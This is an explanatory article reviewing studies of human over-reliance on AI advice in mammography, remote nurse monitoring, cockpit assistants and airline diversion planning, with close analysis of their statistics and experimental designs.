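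How readers respond to each error is harder to predict, because frequent failures in a test may make them warier of the software than they would be at work. In the British test set, 14 of the 20 mammograms that the software passed as normal contained cancer. The readers therefore had good reason to ignore the software, yet they still missed more cancers than they had without it. In routine screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer to find, so an unmarked mammogram is almost always normal and a reader has much better reason to move on quickly. But these readers were new to the software, and they might learn with experience where it tends to fail.

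In live use, radiologists can also rely too little on AI. A Stockholm hospital used AI as an independent third reader for about 55,000 women in 2021 and 2022. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, clinicians recalled the woman in 4.6% of cases, according to DOTmed, a trade publication. When only one radiologist flagged it, they recalled her in 14.2%, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, think this could reduce the benefit of AI in screening. Training radiologists to distrust AI because of the mammography experiments could make this under-reliance worse.

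## Nurses monitoring patients remotely: tests with good, mediocre and bad predictions

In many of the radiology experiments, the AI was wrong so often that readers' average scores are a poor guide to ordinary practice. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, instead measured how people perform when a tool's advice is good, mediocre or very poor. Their 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* also included a condition without AI, which the Lahore trial lacked, so it can measure both the benefit of good predictions and the harm of bad ones.

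### Ten patients on a remote display

The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. The researchers counted higher concern for emergency patients and lower concern for the others as better performance (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025).

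Every display showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and lab results. The researchers compared four versions:

- no AI help
- a prediction, shown as a solid red bar, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, in per cent
- annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

The tool was an early-warning algorithm, not an LLM. It produced a number and marks on a chart, so its influence can't have come from fluent prose.

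A nurse who monitors patients remotely works much like a control room operator. She sees her patients only through a display, most alarms are false, and a real problem may develop slowly. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account of the study, draws this parallel with two imagined cases. In one, a dashboard rates a patient as low-risk while his heart rate rises slowly for hours. In the other, a nuclear plant's warning system labels a gradual drop in coolant pressure as benign. The experiment was calmer than either case because participants worked through the patients one after another.

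### How a loss can exceed 100%

Ohio State University reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60% and that the most inaccurate ones worsened it by over 100%. AI Frontiers gives slightly different ranges, reporting that participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss above 100% would be impossible if performance meant the share of correct answers. The researchers instead compared the change in concern with how well participants told emergency patients from the others without AI:

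**effect of the AI = change in concern in the right direction ÷ (concern for emergency patients − concern for other patients, both without AI)**

Suppose participants without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. An accurate prediction that raises concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8 has an effect of 1.8 ÷ 3, or +60%. A misleading one that lowers it from 7 to 3.7 has an effect of −3.3 ÷ 3, or −110%, and leaves the nurse less concerned about the emergency patient than participants without AI are about other patients on average. If another misleading prediction raised her concern for a stable patient by the same amount, from 4 to 7.3, she would attend to the stable patient first.

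The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants without AI handled easily, so person and algorithm might have made up for each other's weaknesses. Instead, participants who saw misleading predictions lost their advantage on those cases. This fits the definition of over-reliance, at least at the group level, because the condition without AI shows that participants could have done better.

An average could easily hide this. Suppose a tool's predictions were always either good, improving performance by 60%, or bad, reducing it by 108% (the middle of each range). The tool would raise average performance as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were bad. If it badly misled nurses about one patient in five, the average improvement in a trial would still be about 26%.

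### Why the annotations made little difference

Adding annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results, even when the marked data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker, so participants used them when no percentage was on the screen.

One likely reason is that a prediction gives the nurse a conclusion, while an annotation leaves the nurse to work one out. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, rank displays from least to most assertive: showing data neutrally, highlighting some of it, and recommending something or stating an inference. They warn that misleading assertive displays can substantially degrade people's performance.

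The rating scale may have added to the effect. A predicted risk of 20% converts easily into a concern of 2 out of 10, whereas a marked rise in heart rate has no obvious equivalent on the scale. The red bar was also hard to miss, and because its appearance did not vary across the four versions, the experiment can't separate the effect of its prominence from that of its content. Researchers could test both explanations by asking some participants whether they would call a doctor, in place of the rating, and showing others the same percentage in small grey type.

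A recommendation can also change how people read the rest of the evidence. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, tested three versions of a flight-planning tool on 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. An early suggestion from the computer influenced how they assessed the situation and weighed the alternatives, and a poor suggestion could lead to a poor decision. Among the pilots, one design led four times as many to accept a poor change to the flight plan (Smith, McCoy and colleagues, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*).

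According to Hayes, Larson and Ravinder in *Weasel*, the flight-planning tool still raised average performance. Its poor suggestions saved fuel but took risks that human planners considered unnecessary. People who explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution seemed less affected. In the nursing study, the red bar may similarly have influenced how participants read the annotations if they noticed it first.

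This explanation fits the researchers' follow-up analyses. AI Frontiers reports that participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right, and that their errors did not come from lack of effort or a conscious decision to defer to the AI. Skitka's students, by contrast, made more errors if they felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges. If the nurses were trying and were still misled, telling them to be more careful would probably not help much.

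Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that a display help people see where the machine's model of the situation is wrong, even if the machine cannot detect the error itself. For example, it could show the data the algorithm used beside the data it left out. A nurse might then notice that a reassuring prediction relied on only the last hour of readings, although the patient's heart rate had been rising for eight hours. The annotations in the study marked relevant data, which is slightly different from showing what the algorithm used and left out. Jalaeian and colleagues base the recommendation mainly on existing research and feedback from practitioners, and they say it still needs testing.

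### Joint activity testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods call their method joint activity testing. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as measuring how people and machine perform together as the challenge to them increases. In the nursing study, much of the challenge came from the quality of the predictions. A hospital or plant could apply the method like this:

1. Run the tool on past cases whose outcomes are known.
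2. Choose cases that span its performance, from good to very poor.
3. Have people handle these cases with the tool and without it.
4. Plot the joint performance on each case against the tool's own performance, and add the results of people working alone for comparison.

The tool starts to do harm where the joint curve drops below the unaided one. A steep drop indicates brittleness, a collapse in performance under difficult conditions.

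This invented example shows why the whole curve matters. Two tools each advise on 1,000 cases, and their advice is good, mediocre and very poor equally often. The table gives the number of decisions that people get right.

| Quality of the tool's advice | Cases | No tool | With tool A | With tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 640 | 760 | 740 |
| Mediocre | 150 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Very poor | 50 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
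| All | 1,000 | 800 | 890 | 890 |

Both tools raise overall accuracy from 80% to 89%. When the advice is very poor, however, people get only 20% of decisions right with tool A and 60% with tool B, compared with 80% with no tool. Per 1,000 decisions, tool A prevents 120 errors on cases with good advice and adds 30 on cases with very poor advice, so it does more harm than good if an added error is more than four times as harmful as a prevented one. Tool B prevents 100 errors and adds 10, so for it the threshold is ten times.

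A buyer can also use the separate rows to estimate accuracy at other hospitals. Suppose another hospital's patients are less like those the tools were built for, so the advice is very poor in 20% of cases and good in only 65%. If people responded to each kind of advice as before, accuracy would fall to about 78% with A, which is worse than with no tool, but only to about 84% with B.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how accurate an AI system must be for nurses to use it safely. The model estimates errors by multiplying how much people rely on the AI by how often it is wrong. For novices on complex tasks, the AI must be at least about 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%. Tajima calls such thresholds illustrative, since the data on reliance came from laypeople predicting the outcomes of speed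 dates. The model also assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong advice, so a single accuracy threshold would not distinguish tool A from tool B.

Morey and Rayo want to use their curves to help anticipate untested situations. Estimating a point between two tested cases is reasonable if performance changes smoothly. Extending the curve to failures worse than any tested is much riskier, because people might notice that something is wrong or be misled even further.

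The researchers have used the method in several fields, and AI Frontiers reports that every test revealed significant vulnerabilities in tools that had looked impressive on their own. They caution against only patching the failures a test finds, since others will remain and a patch can introduce new ones. They think evaluation should focus on helping people recognise and recover from failures they have not met before. They acknowledge that the tests need expertise, and cost more and take longer than automated tests of an algorithm alone.

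These accounts come from the method's developers, and Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* promotes the method for commercial use in aviation, defence and other fields. McCarthy's *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), an outside review written before the nursing study appeared, calls the group's work promising but not yet definitive. But others also support testing people and AI together, including Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), who argue that AI evaluation in general should move towards this.

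### Students, ratings and only ten patients

If everyone completed the task, the 462 participants produced 4,620 ratings, but all for the same ten patients. Few of those patients can be at either end of the range, so the loss of 96% to 120% may depend heavily on one or two of them. Adding ten patients would probably have been more informative than adding 400 students.

The size of the loss also depends on the choice of cases. Performance could fall a lot where the algorithm failed on patients whom participants would have judged easily on their own. Bad advice would do less damage on cases that were hard for both the participants and the algorithm. Because the researchers deliberately included poor predictions, the study does not show how often such losses would occur on a ward.

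Students made up 97% of the participants. The 12 licensed nurses could give at most 120 ratings, an average of three for each combination of patient and display, which is too few to show whether they resisted bad predictions better than students did. Experience partly protected radiologists from bad AI advice, and studies of other staff found a similar effect. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and by 4.8 points across all participants.

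Tajima also cites a study of 223 physicians and nurses who assessed wounds with AI advice. Wrong recommendations made them less accurate, but those with more work experience were less susceptible. According to AI Frontiers, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Both findings can be true, because experienced nurses can do better on average even if experience doesn't reliably predict which nurses will catch an error.

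The exposure was short as well, and months of use could shift the curve in either direction.

Participants only rated their concern, whereas a nurse on a ward can visit the patient, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague. If she calls a doctor whenever her concern reaches 7, she will still call when it falls from 10 to 8, but a fall from 7 to 6 delays treatment. The percentages therefore don't show how many emergencies nurses would miss. The rating also leaves out workload and situation awareness, which researchers have measured in simulated plant control rooms.

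Trials in working hospitals can measure patient outcomes. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a study in which CONCERN, an early-warning tool, shortened the average stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5%, while transfers to intensive care became about 25% more likely. These averages are good news for patients overall, but they don't show how nurses responded when the tool was wrong. Researchers could find out by comparing how quickly nurses reacted to patients who deteriorated after a reassuring prediction with how quickly they reacted to similar patients on wards without the tool.

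## Pilots with a chat assistant in the cockpit: mountain take-offs and the Learjet trials

Participants in the Ohio State experiment saw the algorithm's prediction whether or not they wanted it, but a chat assistant normally gives advice only when asked. A pilot with a chat assistant can therefore crash after following bad advice or after getting no advice, and only the first is clearly a case of over-reliance. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) reports that more than a dozen companies are working on AI products for the cockpit, so it will soon be necessary to distinguish the two kinds of crash.

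### Two take-offs at Telluride

*A Pilot Study*, a 2025 workshop paper by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues from MIT and the company Dynamic Object Language Labs, reports a simulator experiment with 23 volunteer pilots. Each pilot planned and flew a cargo flight out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in a single-engine Beech G36. The researchers loaded the aircraft to its maximum legal weight and set the temperature to 39°C. Hot air is thin, so the aircraft performed as it normally would at about 14,000 feet, some 5,000 feet above the airport's real height. It could take off and climb, but with little margin.

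The researchers randomly gave each pilot one of two assistants:

- LISA, which the team had built itself, read the flight data from the simulator, compared the situation with past accidents and gave short warnings without waiting for a question.
- The chat assistant was Claude 3 Opus, an LLM from the company Anthropic, with aircraft manuals, runway information and instructional flying videos to draw on. Pilots could speak or type to it. The researchers encouraged them to use it but did not require it.

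In the engine-failure scenario, the engine delivered only part of its power from the start. The only visible sign was a tachometer reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the usual 2,650 to 2,700. Even a very skilled pilot could hardly have climbed away, so pilots could pass only by rejecting the take-off.

In the runway scenario, the engine was healthy and the aircraft stood on runway 09, facing east into a 10-knot wind. Pilots normally take off into the wind, but runway 09 slopes upwards and leads into a box canyon, a valley closed at the far end. Runway 27, the same strip in the opposite direction, was safer despite the tailwind. The pilots also had to set the flaps, the movable surfaces on the back of the wing. The aircraft's 419-page handbook calls for flaps up in these conditions, whereas most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended. After take-off,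 a pilot who pulled the nose up to climb faster would lose speed and could stall. The scenario ended when the pilot reached 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains, or crashed for the second time.

| | Chat assistant | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the take-off with the faulty engine | 0% | 80% |
| Climbed clear in the runway scenario | 36% | 100% |

Eleven pilots had the chat assistant, so the 36% is four of them. Arnold and colleagues do not give the size of the LISA group, but 80% would fit eight out of ten. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance in groups of that size.

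If ten pilots flew with LISA, the results leave out two of the 23 pilots, perhaps because they declined to fly. The researchers considered refusal a safe choice but reported only on pilots who flew, so the table would omit any success either assistant had in persuading a pilot to stay on the ground.

### Two crashes after a wrong answer about flaps

Nine of the eleven pilots had stopped using the chat assistant by the time of the runway scenario. Many had found it long-winded. The other two used it and got a wrong answer about flaps. Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025), a promotional profile of Paul Robertson, who led the work on LISA, explains that the assistant recommended partial flaps, as is usual in other light aircraft. Both pilots lost control and crashed.

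These two cases fit the definition of over-reliance because the advice was wrong and the right setting was in the handbook, which the pilots had unlimited time to study while planning the flight. The assistant could also search the handbook, so giving a model the right manual does not guarantee that it will use it correctly.

However, the two pilots had probably not given up a correct judgement. Arnold and colleagues write that most pilots already assumed that partial flaps were right, and that the assistant's answer reassured a pilot who had doubts. The answer did harm by ending a search that might have led to the handbook. The usual reliance scores would miss this if the pilot's first answer matched the advice. An investigator could detect it by asking each pilot, before she consults the assistant, which flap setting she intends to use and how confident she is in it, and then recording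 whether she still opens the handbook.

It is also uncertain how much the advice mattered to the outcome. The published figures allow a breakdown of the eleven pilots:

| Runway scenario, chat group | Climbed clear | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant and got wrong advice | 0 | 2 |
| Did not use the assistant | 4 | 5 |

More than half of the pilots who ignored the assistant also crashed. If the two who used it had faced the same odds, there would have been about a 31% chance of both crashing even without bad advice. Arnold and colleagues write in their abstract that the assistant "led directly to two crashes", but in their results they say only that its advice contributed. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because extended flaps reduce climb performance in these conditions and the aircraft had almost none to spare. Replaying the two take-offs with the flaps up would have better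 shown whether the flap setting was decisive.

According to Scientia, some pilots trusted the wrong answers because the assistant was otherwise knowledgeable. That is plausible, but excessive trust was not the typical reaction, since nine of the eleven pilots had lost interest in the assistant after one flight. Robertson is also president of Dynamic Object Language Labs, and his team is turning LISA into a line of products called First Officer, so he stands to gain if the chat assistant fails.

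### Crashes without any advice

The chat group failed 18 times, 11 with the faulty engine and 7 in the runway scenario. Arnold and colleagues link only two of these failures to something the assistant told a pilot.

The engine failure shows how a chat assistant can be useless without being wrong. LISA received the engine speed from the simulator. The researchers describe no such connection for the chat assistant, which knew the aircraft type and route but apparently not the instrument readings. To get help, a pilot would have had to notice the low reading during the take-off run, suspect that it mattered and ask the assistant about it in the few seconds left. A pilot who already suspected a problem had good reason to stop without asking, and a more accurate model would not have helped a pilot who never asked.

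Alternatively, the assistant may have caused some of these crashes. The researchers had told all the pilots to expect some form of automated assistance. A pilot who expected it to warn of problems might have been reassured when no warning came and checked the tachometer less. Missing a problem for that reason would be an omission error, much like those Skitka's students made when their aid failed to announce an event. Skitka could attribute such errors to the aid because she also tested students without one. Arnold and colleagues had no group without AI, so they cannot show whether the chat assistant made pilots less watchful, more watchful or neither.

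The accidents behind the scenarios show that trained pilots can make similar mistakes with no AI on board. The engine failure scenario is based on a 2022 crash in Keene, New Hampshire. NHPR's *Maintenance, pilot failure are cited in report on fatal 2022 New Hampshire plane crash* (2024) reports that investigators blamed improper maintenance and the failure to abort the take-off. A flight instructor and a commercially licensed pilot were aboard, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Beechcraft A24R Sierra 200 N8020R, Friday 21 October 2022*.

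The runway scenario draws on a 2020 crash near Telluride. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, states in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* that the pilot flew for an airline and had about 5,750 hours of experience. He took off from runway 27, the safer direction in the experiment, but turned east into the canyon before he had gained enough height. Accident reports cannot supply the missing comparison because they describe pilots who crashed and leave out those who noticed a weak engine and stopped.

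The closest match to an unaided group is the nine pilots who ignored the assistant in the runway scenario, four of whom climbed clear. They are a poor substitute because they chose to ignore it and had just crashed with the faulty engine and learned why. Pilots in both groups could also use a web browser and an ordinary version of Claude while planning. Arnold and colleagues do not report what the pilots asked Claude, so AI advice may have influenced some decisions before the pilots reached the simulator.

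### How far LISA's advantage goes

Unlike the chat assistant, LISA had live flight data, spoke without being asked, kept its messages short and drew on accident reports from the same official source as the scenarios. Any of these differences could account for much of its advantage. A chat assistant with live data and the ability to interrupt might have done nearly as well. LISA might also do worse on a fault that no past accident resembles.

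The experiment also provides little evidence about over-reliance on LISA. Arnold and colleagues mention no case in which LISA gave a wrong warning, so the results show only that most pilots accepted correct ones. One new pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice, a clear case of under-reliance, and then blamed LISA for failing to prevent the accidents. To test for over-reliance, the researchers could have LISA falsely report low engine power on some take-offs while the tachometer reads normally. A pilot who stopped without looking at the tachometer would be making a commission error. That error would do little harm at low speed on a long runway, but it could cause an accident late in the take-off run on a short mountain runway.

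The pilots' ratings of the assistants would have been a poor measure of how they used them. Some pilots who gave the chat assistant 3 or 4 out of 5 later said they had hardly used it and felt unable to judge it, or had not wanted to offend the team.

The study is limited as evidence about professionals because private pilots were over-represented and airline pilots, who train regularly for emergencies and usually fly in pairs, were under-represented. Everyone flew alone on home-simulator equipment that did not move, after ten minutes of practice in a different aircraft. But they knew that the scenarios came from real accidents, which should have made them more suspicious than usual. LISA's advantage does not seem to come from better pilots, since its group included the two least experienced.

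Claude 3 Opus is now an old model, and a current one might well get the flap setting right. That would remove the cause of the two crashes that followed wrong advice, but it would not help the pilots who had stopped asking.

### An assistant that switches itself on

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), from a Stanford University laboratory, connected GPT-4o to a simulated Airbus A320neo, so that the model received flight data, warning messages, weather and extracts from the manuals. Pilots could question the model, and it also offered guidance without being asked when the aircraft's main warning or caution alert came on. This would help with many emergencies, but probably not with the engine problem at Telluride, where the only sign was a slightly low number on a dial and no alert would have triggered the guidance.

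Three professional pilots tried the system in two scenarios, a suspected fuel leak in cruise and the loss of two hydraulic pumps during an approach in poor weather. They particularly liked its suggestions of where to divert. Those who followed its advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not, but Schlichting and colleagues caution that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. A pilot who follows advice without checking it will usually finish sooner, whether the advice is right or wrong.

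### Twenty-four test-pilot students in a Learjet

The same laboratory then built an assistant that runs on an iPad and tested it in a real aircraft with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. When a pilot reports a problem, such as a warning light, the assistant searches checklists and manuals and returns guidance within seconds. Beach describes two sets of trials in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*. In a motion simulator at Stanford, the researchers staged rare, complex and cascading failures too dangerous to try in flight. At Edwards Air Force Base, 24 students at the school flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers aimed to measure its effect on workload, decision-making and the diagnosis of ambiguous system failures.

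In January 2026 the team was still analysing the results and planned to publish a paper, and FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, gave the same account. No such paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Neither article mentions the assistant giving wrong advice, either by mistake or because the researchers planted errors. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the laboratory, said that the team had worked extensively to reduce invented answers, but that describes the design, not a measured error rate. So far, the trials provide no evidence for or against over-reliance.

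The design has a clear advantage over the Telluride study because every pilot also flew without the assistant, so the results could show how much it helps. If everyone flew without the assistant first, however, practice could explain part of any improvement. If one scenario was easier, the researchers would have to alternate which one pilots flew with help. The public accounts do not describe how the team handled either problem.

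Measuring over-reliance would also require that the pilots receive some wrong advice. If each of the 24 flights with the assistant depended on one crucial answer, and 5% of such answers were wrong, the flights would produce about one wrong answer on average, with a 29% chance of none. Researchers could solve this by planting errors, preferably in the motion simulator, since a false emergency procedure in a real Learjet could endanger the crew. The existing recordings may still be informative. Beach quotes Jorge Cervantes, a student on the test team, as saying that the flights helped him understand what information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. If the team logged those exchanges, it could check how often a pilot confirmed the assistant's guidance in the manual before acting.

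Students at a test-pilot school are also an unusual group. They are learning to find faults in equipment, so they may check a new tool more carefully than a pilot who has used it on every flight for a year.

### Testing the model without a pilot

Researchers can study a model's errors far more easily without a human pilot. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLMs on 73 emergency tasks in a software cockpit, based on the handbooks of two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44-180. The model acted as the pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments and works the switches while a colleague flies. It also had to decide when it had finished. A run counted as a success only if the model met every goal drawn from the handbook and broke no safety rule.

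The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs, and the weakest in 12.3%. GPT-5.6-sol broke a safety rule in fewer than 3% of runs, and most of its failures were safe but incomplete. Across all 12 models, in two-thirds of failed runs the model achieved the critical outcome but left other required items undone.

Incomplete procedures could be especially hard for a pilot to catch because, as with the unannounced events in Skitka's experiments, nothing prompts her to look for the missing step.

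Yuan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task to measure consistency. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on all three attempts in 53.4% of tasks. Given its overall success rate, about a quarter of its successful attempts were on tasks that it failed at least once. When it left out a step, it had usually carried out that step in another attempt at the same task. An airline that tests each procedure only once could therefore approve a tool that fails on the next attempt.

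A written test would be even less useful for predicting how well a model handles an emergency. Six of the models answered 74% to 89% of multiple-choice aviation questions correctly but completed only 12% to 59% of the emergency tasks.

In some of the errors, as with the wrong flap advice at Telluride, the model applied a sensible general rule to an aircraft whose handbook requires something else. Yuan and colleagues read the reasoning of four models in failed runs. For an engine fire in the Piper, three closed the cowl flap, which controls the flow of cooling air, to starve the fire of oxygen, but the handbook procedure is to open it. During an electrical fire in the Cessna, all four opened the cabin vents to clear the smoke while the fire warning was still on, although the handbook requires the crew to make sure first that the fire is out.

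Stronger models improved less on tasks from the four scenarios where several models gave the same mistaken reason. Across the 12 models, a 10-point higher overall success rate went with a rate about 4 points higher on these tasks, compared with about 12 points on most tasks. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of runs on these tasks and 80% on a comparison set that the weakest models had found equally hard. Some of this gap is expected because Yuan and colleagues chose the four scenarios by looking at failures. But if the pattern holds, a growing share of the errors left in better models will sound right to a trained pilot. A second LLM would probably be a poor safeguard against errors that several models share.

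The benchmark cannot measure how often pilots would miss such errors. If an assistant gives faulty guidance in 27% of emergencies and pilots correct nine faults in ten, about 3% of emergencies still go wrong for this reason. If they correct only three in ten, about 19% do. Pilots might also reject good guidance, which a test of the model alone cannot detect. The 27% figure is not a forecast for a real product, because Yuan and colleagues gave the models no emergency checklists and told them to act without asking the captain questions. The Stanford assistant is built to search such documents, but it is unclear how much that helps, since the assistant at Telluride had the right handbook and still got the flap setting wrong.

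However, a trial with pilots could use the benchmark's recorded failures as examples of wrong advice. An investigator could mix the cowl-flap error and the model's argument for it with correct guidance on other emergencies, then compare pilots who receive this advice with pilots who have only the checklist. Unlike errors inserted by hand, the recorded errors would come with the same persuasive but mistaken reasoning that an assistant might give pilots in flight.

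## Airline pilots choosing where to divert: recommendations or continuous support

Stanford's cockpit assistant could suggest where to divert, meaning where to land when the flight cannot reach its destination. Pilots have to compare distance, fuel, weather and runways, and they currently collect much of this information from separate tools. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways to help. One names the best airports once something has gone wrong, while the other points out relevant constraints throughout the flight and leaves the pilot to work out where to land.

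The 32 participants were professional pilots from four German airlines, all but two of them first officers, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each flew alone in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, with the assistant on a tablet. The assistant scored each airport on criteria such as crosswind and fuel on arrival, using a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, with no LLM or other machine learning.

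### Four versions of the same table

Every version showed a map and a table of the surrounding airports. Eight pilots used each one:

- Baseline showed the table only after the emergency began, with no AI support.
- Recommendations asked the pilot for the type of emergency, then ranked the airports and marked up to three as the best. Yellow and red cells showed criteria that an airport barely met or failed.
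- Continuous support showed the table from the start and coloured possible constraints, such as a wet runway. In an emergency the colours adapted, so a 16-knot crosswind that had been unmarked might now stand out because an engine had failed. This version never ranked or recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

### Three scenarios, one of which exposed over-reliance

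All pilots flew the same scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed soon after take-off on a flight from Geneva to London. The system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. It was a sound choice, which the researchers included to build trust.

In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. Four pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would rather fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected resistance, but 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Seven of the eight baseline pilots also chose Casablanca, so the AI had little effect on the result. Without the baseline group, the researchers could easily have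 mistaken the agreement for over-reliance.

The third scenario contained a less obvious flaw. A power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover, which is nearby and has good ground connections, without considering traffic. Other flights bound for Hamburg were likely to divert there too, and in the real incident behind the scenario Hanover had filled up. The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only what was in the table, and the focus group had raised traffic without prompting, so a trained pilot could reasonably be expected to think of it.

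Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as over-reliant if she chose Hanover without considering traffic. If she asked about traffic, they told her that Hanover was running out of room.

| Airport closure | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
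| Chose another airport for other reasons | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Which differences hold up

Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and correcting for their three comparisons with the baseline would raise the p-value to about 0.06. The increases with continuous support (p = 0.14) and the combined version (p = 0.28) could be due to chance, but this doesn't show that either version is safe. With eight pilots per group, the results for continuous support are compatible with anything from about half the baseline risk to 28 times that risk.

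Zhang and colleagues do not report a test of recommendations against continuous support, the comparison a designer needs. Their method gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.30 for six pilots against four, and about 0.16 for six against three. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) later wrote in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that continuous support led to less over-reliance. The counts differ in that direction but are too small to establish it. If the true rates were 75% and 50%, a study with one flawed scenario would need roughly 60 pilots per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each pilot several flawed scenarios would reduce the number of pilots needed.

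The second row of the table also fits poorly with the idea that continuous support helps pilots notice what the system has missed. Three pilots with continuous support rejected Hanover because of traffic, compared with two who had recommendations. Only the combined group matched the baseline. The row may understate pilots' awareness, though, because a pilot who went straight for Berlin had little reason to think about traffic in Hanover.

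Half of the continuous-support pilots chose Hanover even though nothing on the screen recommended it. The colours seem to have influenced some of them. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the system marked this in red. Baseline pilots dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it, while many pilots who saw the red marking found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe. A highlight can therefore act as advice, much as the annotations did in the Ohio State experiment. An investigator who scores only whether pilots follow explicit recommendations would miss this effect.

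### Faster decisions, with some of the work done earlier

After the engine failure, pilots with continuous support decided an average of 99 seconds faster than the baseline group, although the researchers had expected this support to slow them down. Pilots with the combined version decided 119 seconds faster, and both differences were statistically significant. Pilots with recommendations alone decided 85 seconds faster, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066).

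In the medical emergency, the combined group decided 82 seconds faster than the group with recommendations alone. Zhang and colleagues call this significant at the 10% level (p = 0.073), a more lenient standard than the usual 5%. When Hamburg closed, the pilots were not in a hurry, and decision times did not differ significantly between the groups.

Timing started when the pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode. Pilots with continuous support could do part of the work before then, so their shorter times do not mean that they did less work overall. The shorter wait still benefits a passenger having a heart attack.

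### Reasoning backwards from an answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to the direction in which pilots reason. A pilot who receives a finished recommendation tends to start from it and look for something wrong. With Hanover, she can check the weather, runway and fuel and find them all acceptable. The table has no column for traffic, so she could check every cell carefully and still miss the problem.

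A pilot who reasons forwards starts from the situation. If Hamburg has closed, for example, every aircraft heading there needs another airport, so the nearest large one will be busy. She can work this out before she favours any particular airport.

The pilots' comments as they thought aloud during the scenarios partly support this account. After the engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations started from the airports the system had suggested, while six of the eight with continuous support came up with their own options. In the medical emergency, six pilots in the combined group used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind, as did two in the group with recommendations alone. When Hamburg closed, two pilots with recommendations alone thought of traffic, and both were among the three in their group who had set the suggestions aside.

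Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, adds that reviewing a recommendation is a second task on top of making the decision. In an earlier study, pilots told him and his colleagues that they would not trust AI blindly, but they also rejected the idea of having to question every recommendation. In his experiments with laypeople, who judged people's professions from short biographies, explanations reduced over-reliance in easy cases but became less effective as the cases got harder. This suggests that working backwards from an answer is difficult for someone who has little idea what the right answer would look like.

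However, no single scenario in the study of pilots shows the whole mechanism. Preparation helped most in the medical emergency, where the recommendation was acceptable, but the over-reliance appeared when Hamburg closed. By then the preparation was largely useless, because pilots had planned for an urgent landing and now needed a convenient airport near their destination. Zhang and colleagues could not tell from the recordings whether the combined group used the recommendations differently from the group that had only recommendations. The combined group's lower count may therefore have had nothing to do with forward reasoning.

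The engine failure caused a similar interruption. Pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, then had to work out their position and options again. Continuous support may therefore be least useful after the failures that keep a crew busiest.

### What pilots wanted and what it would cost them

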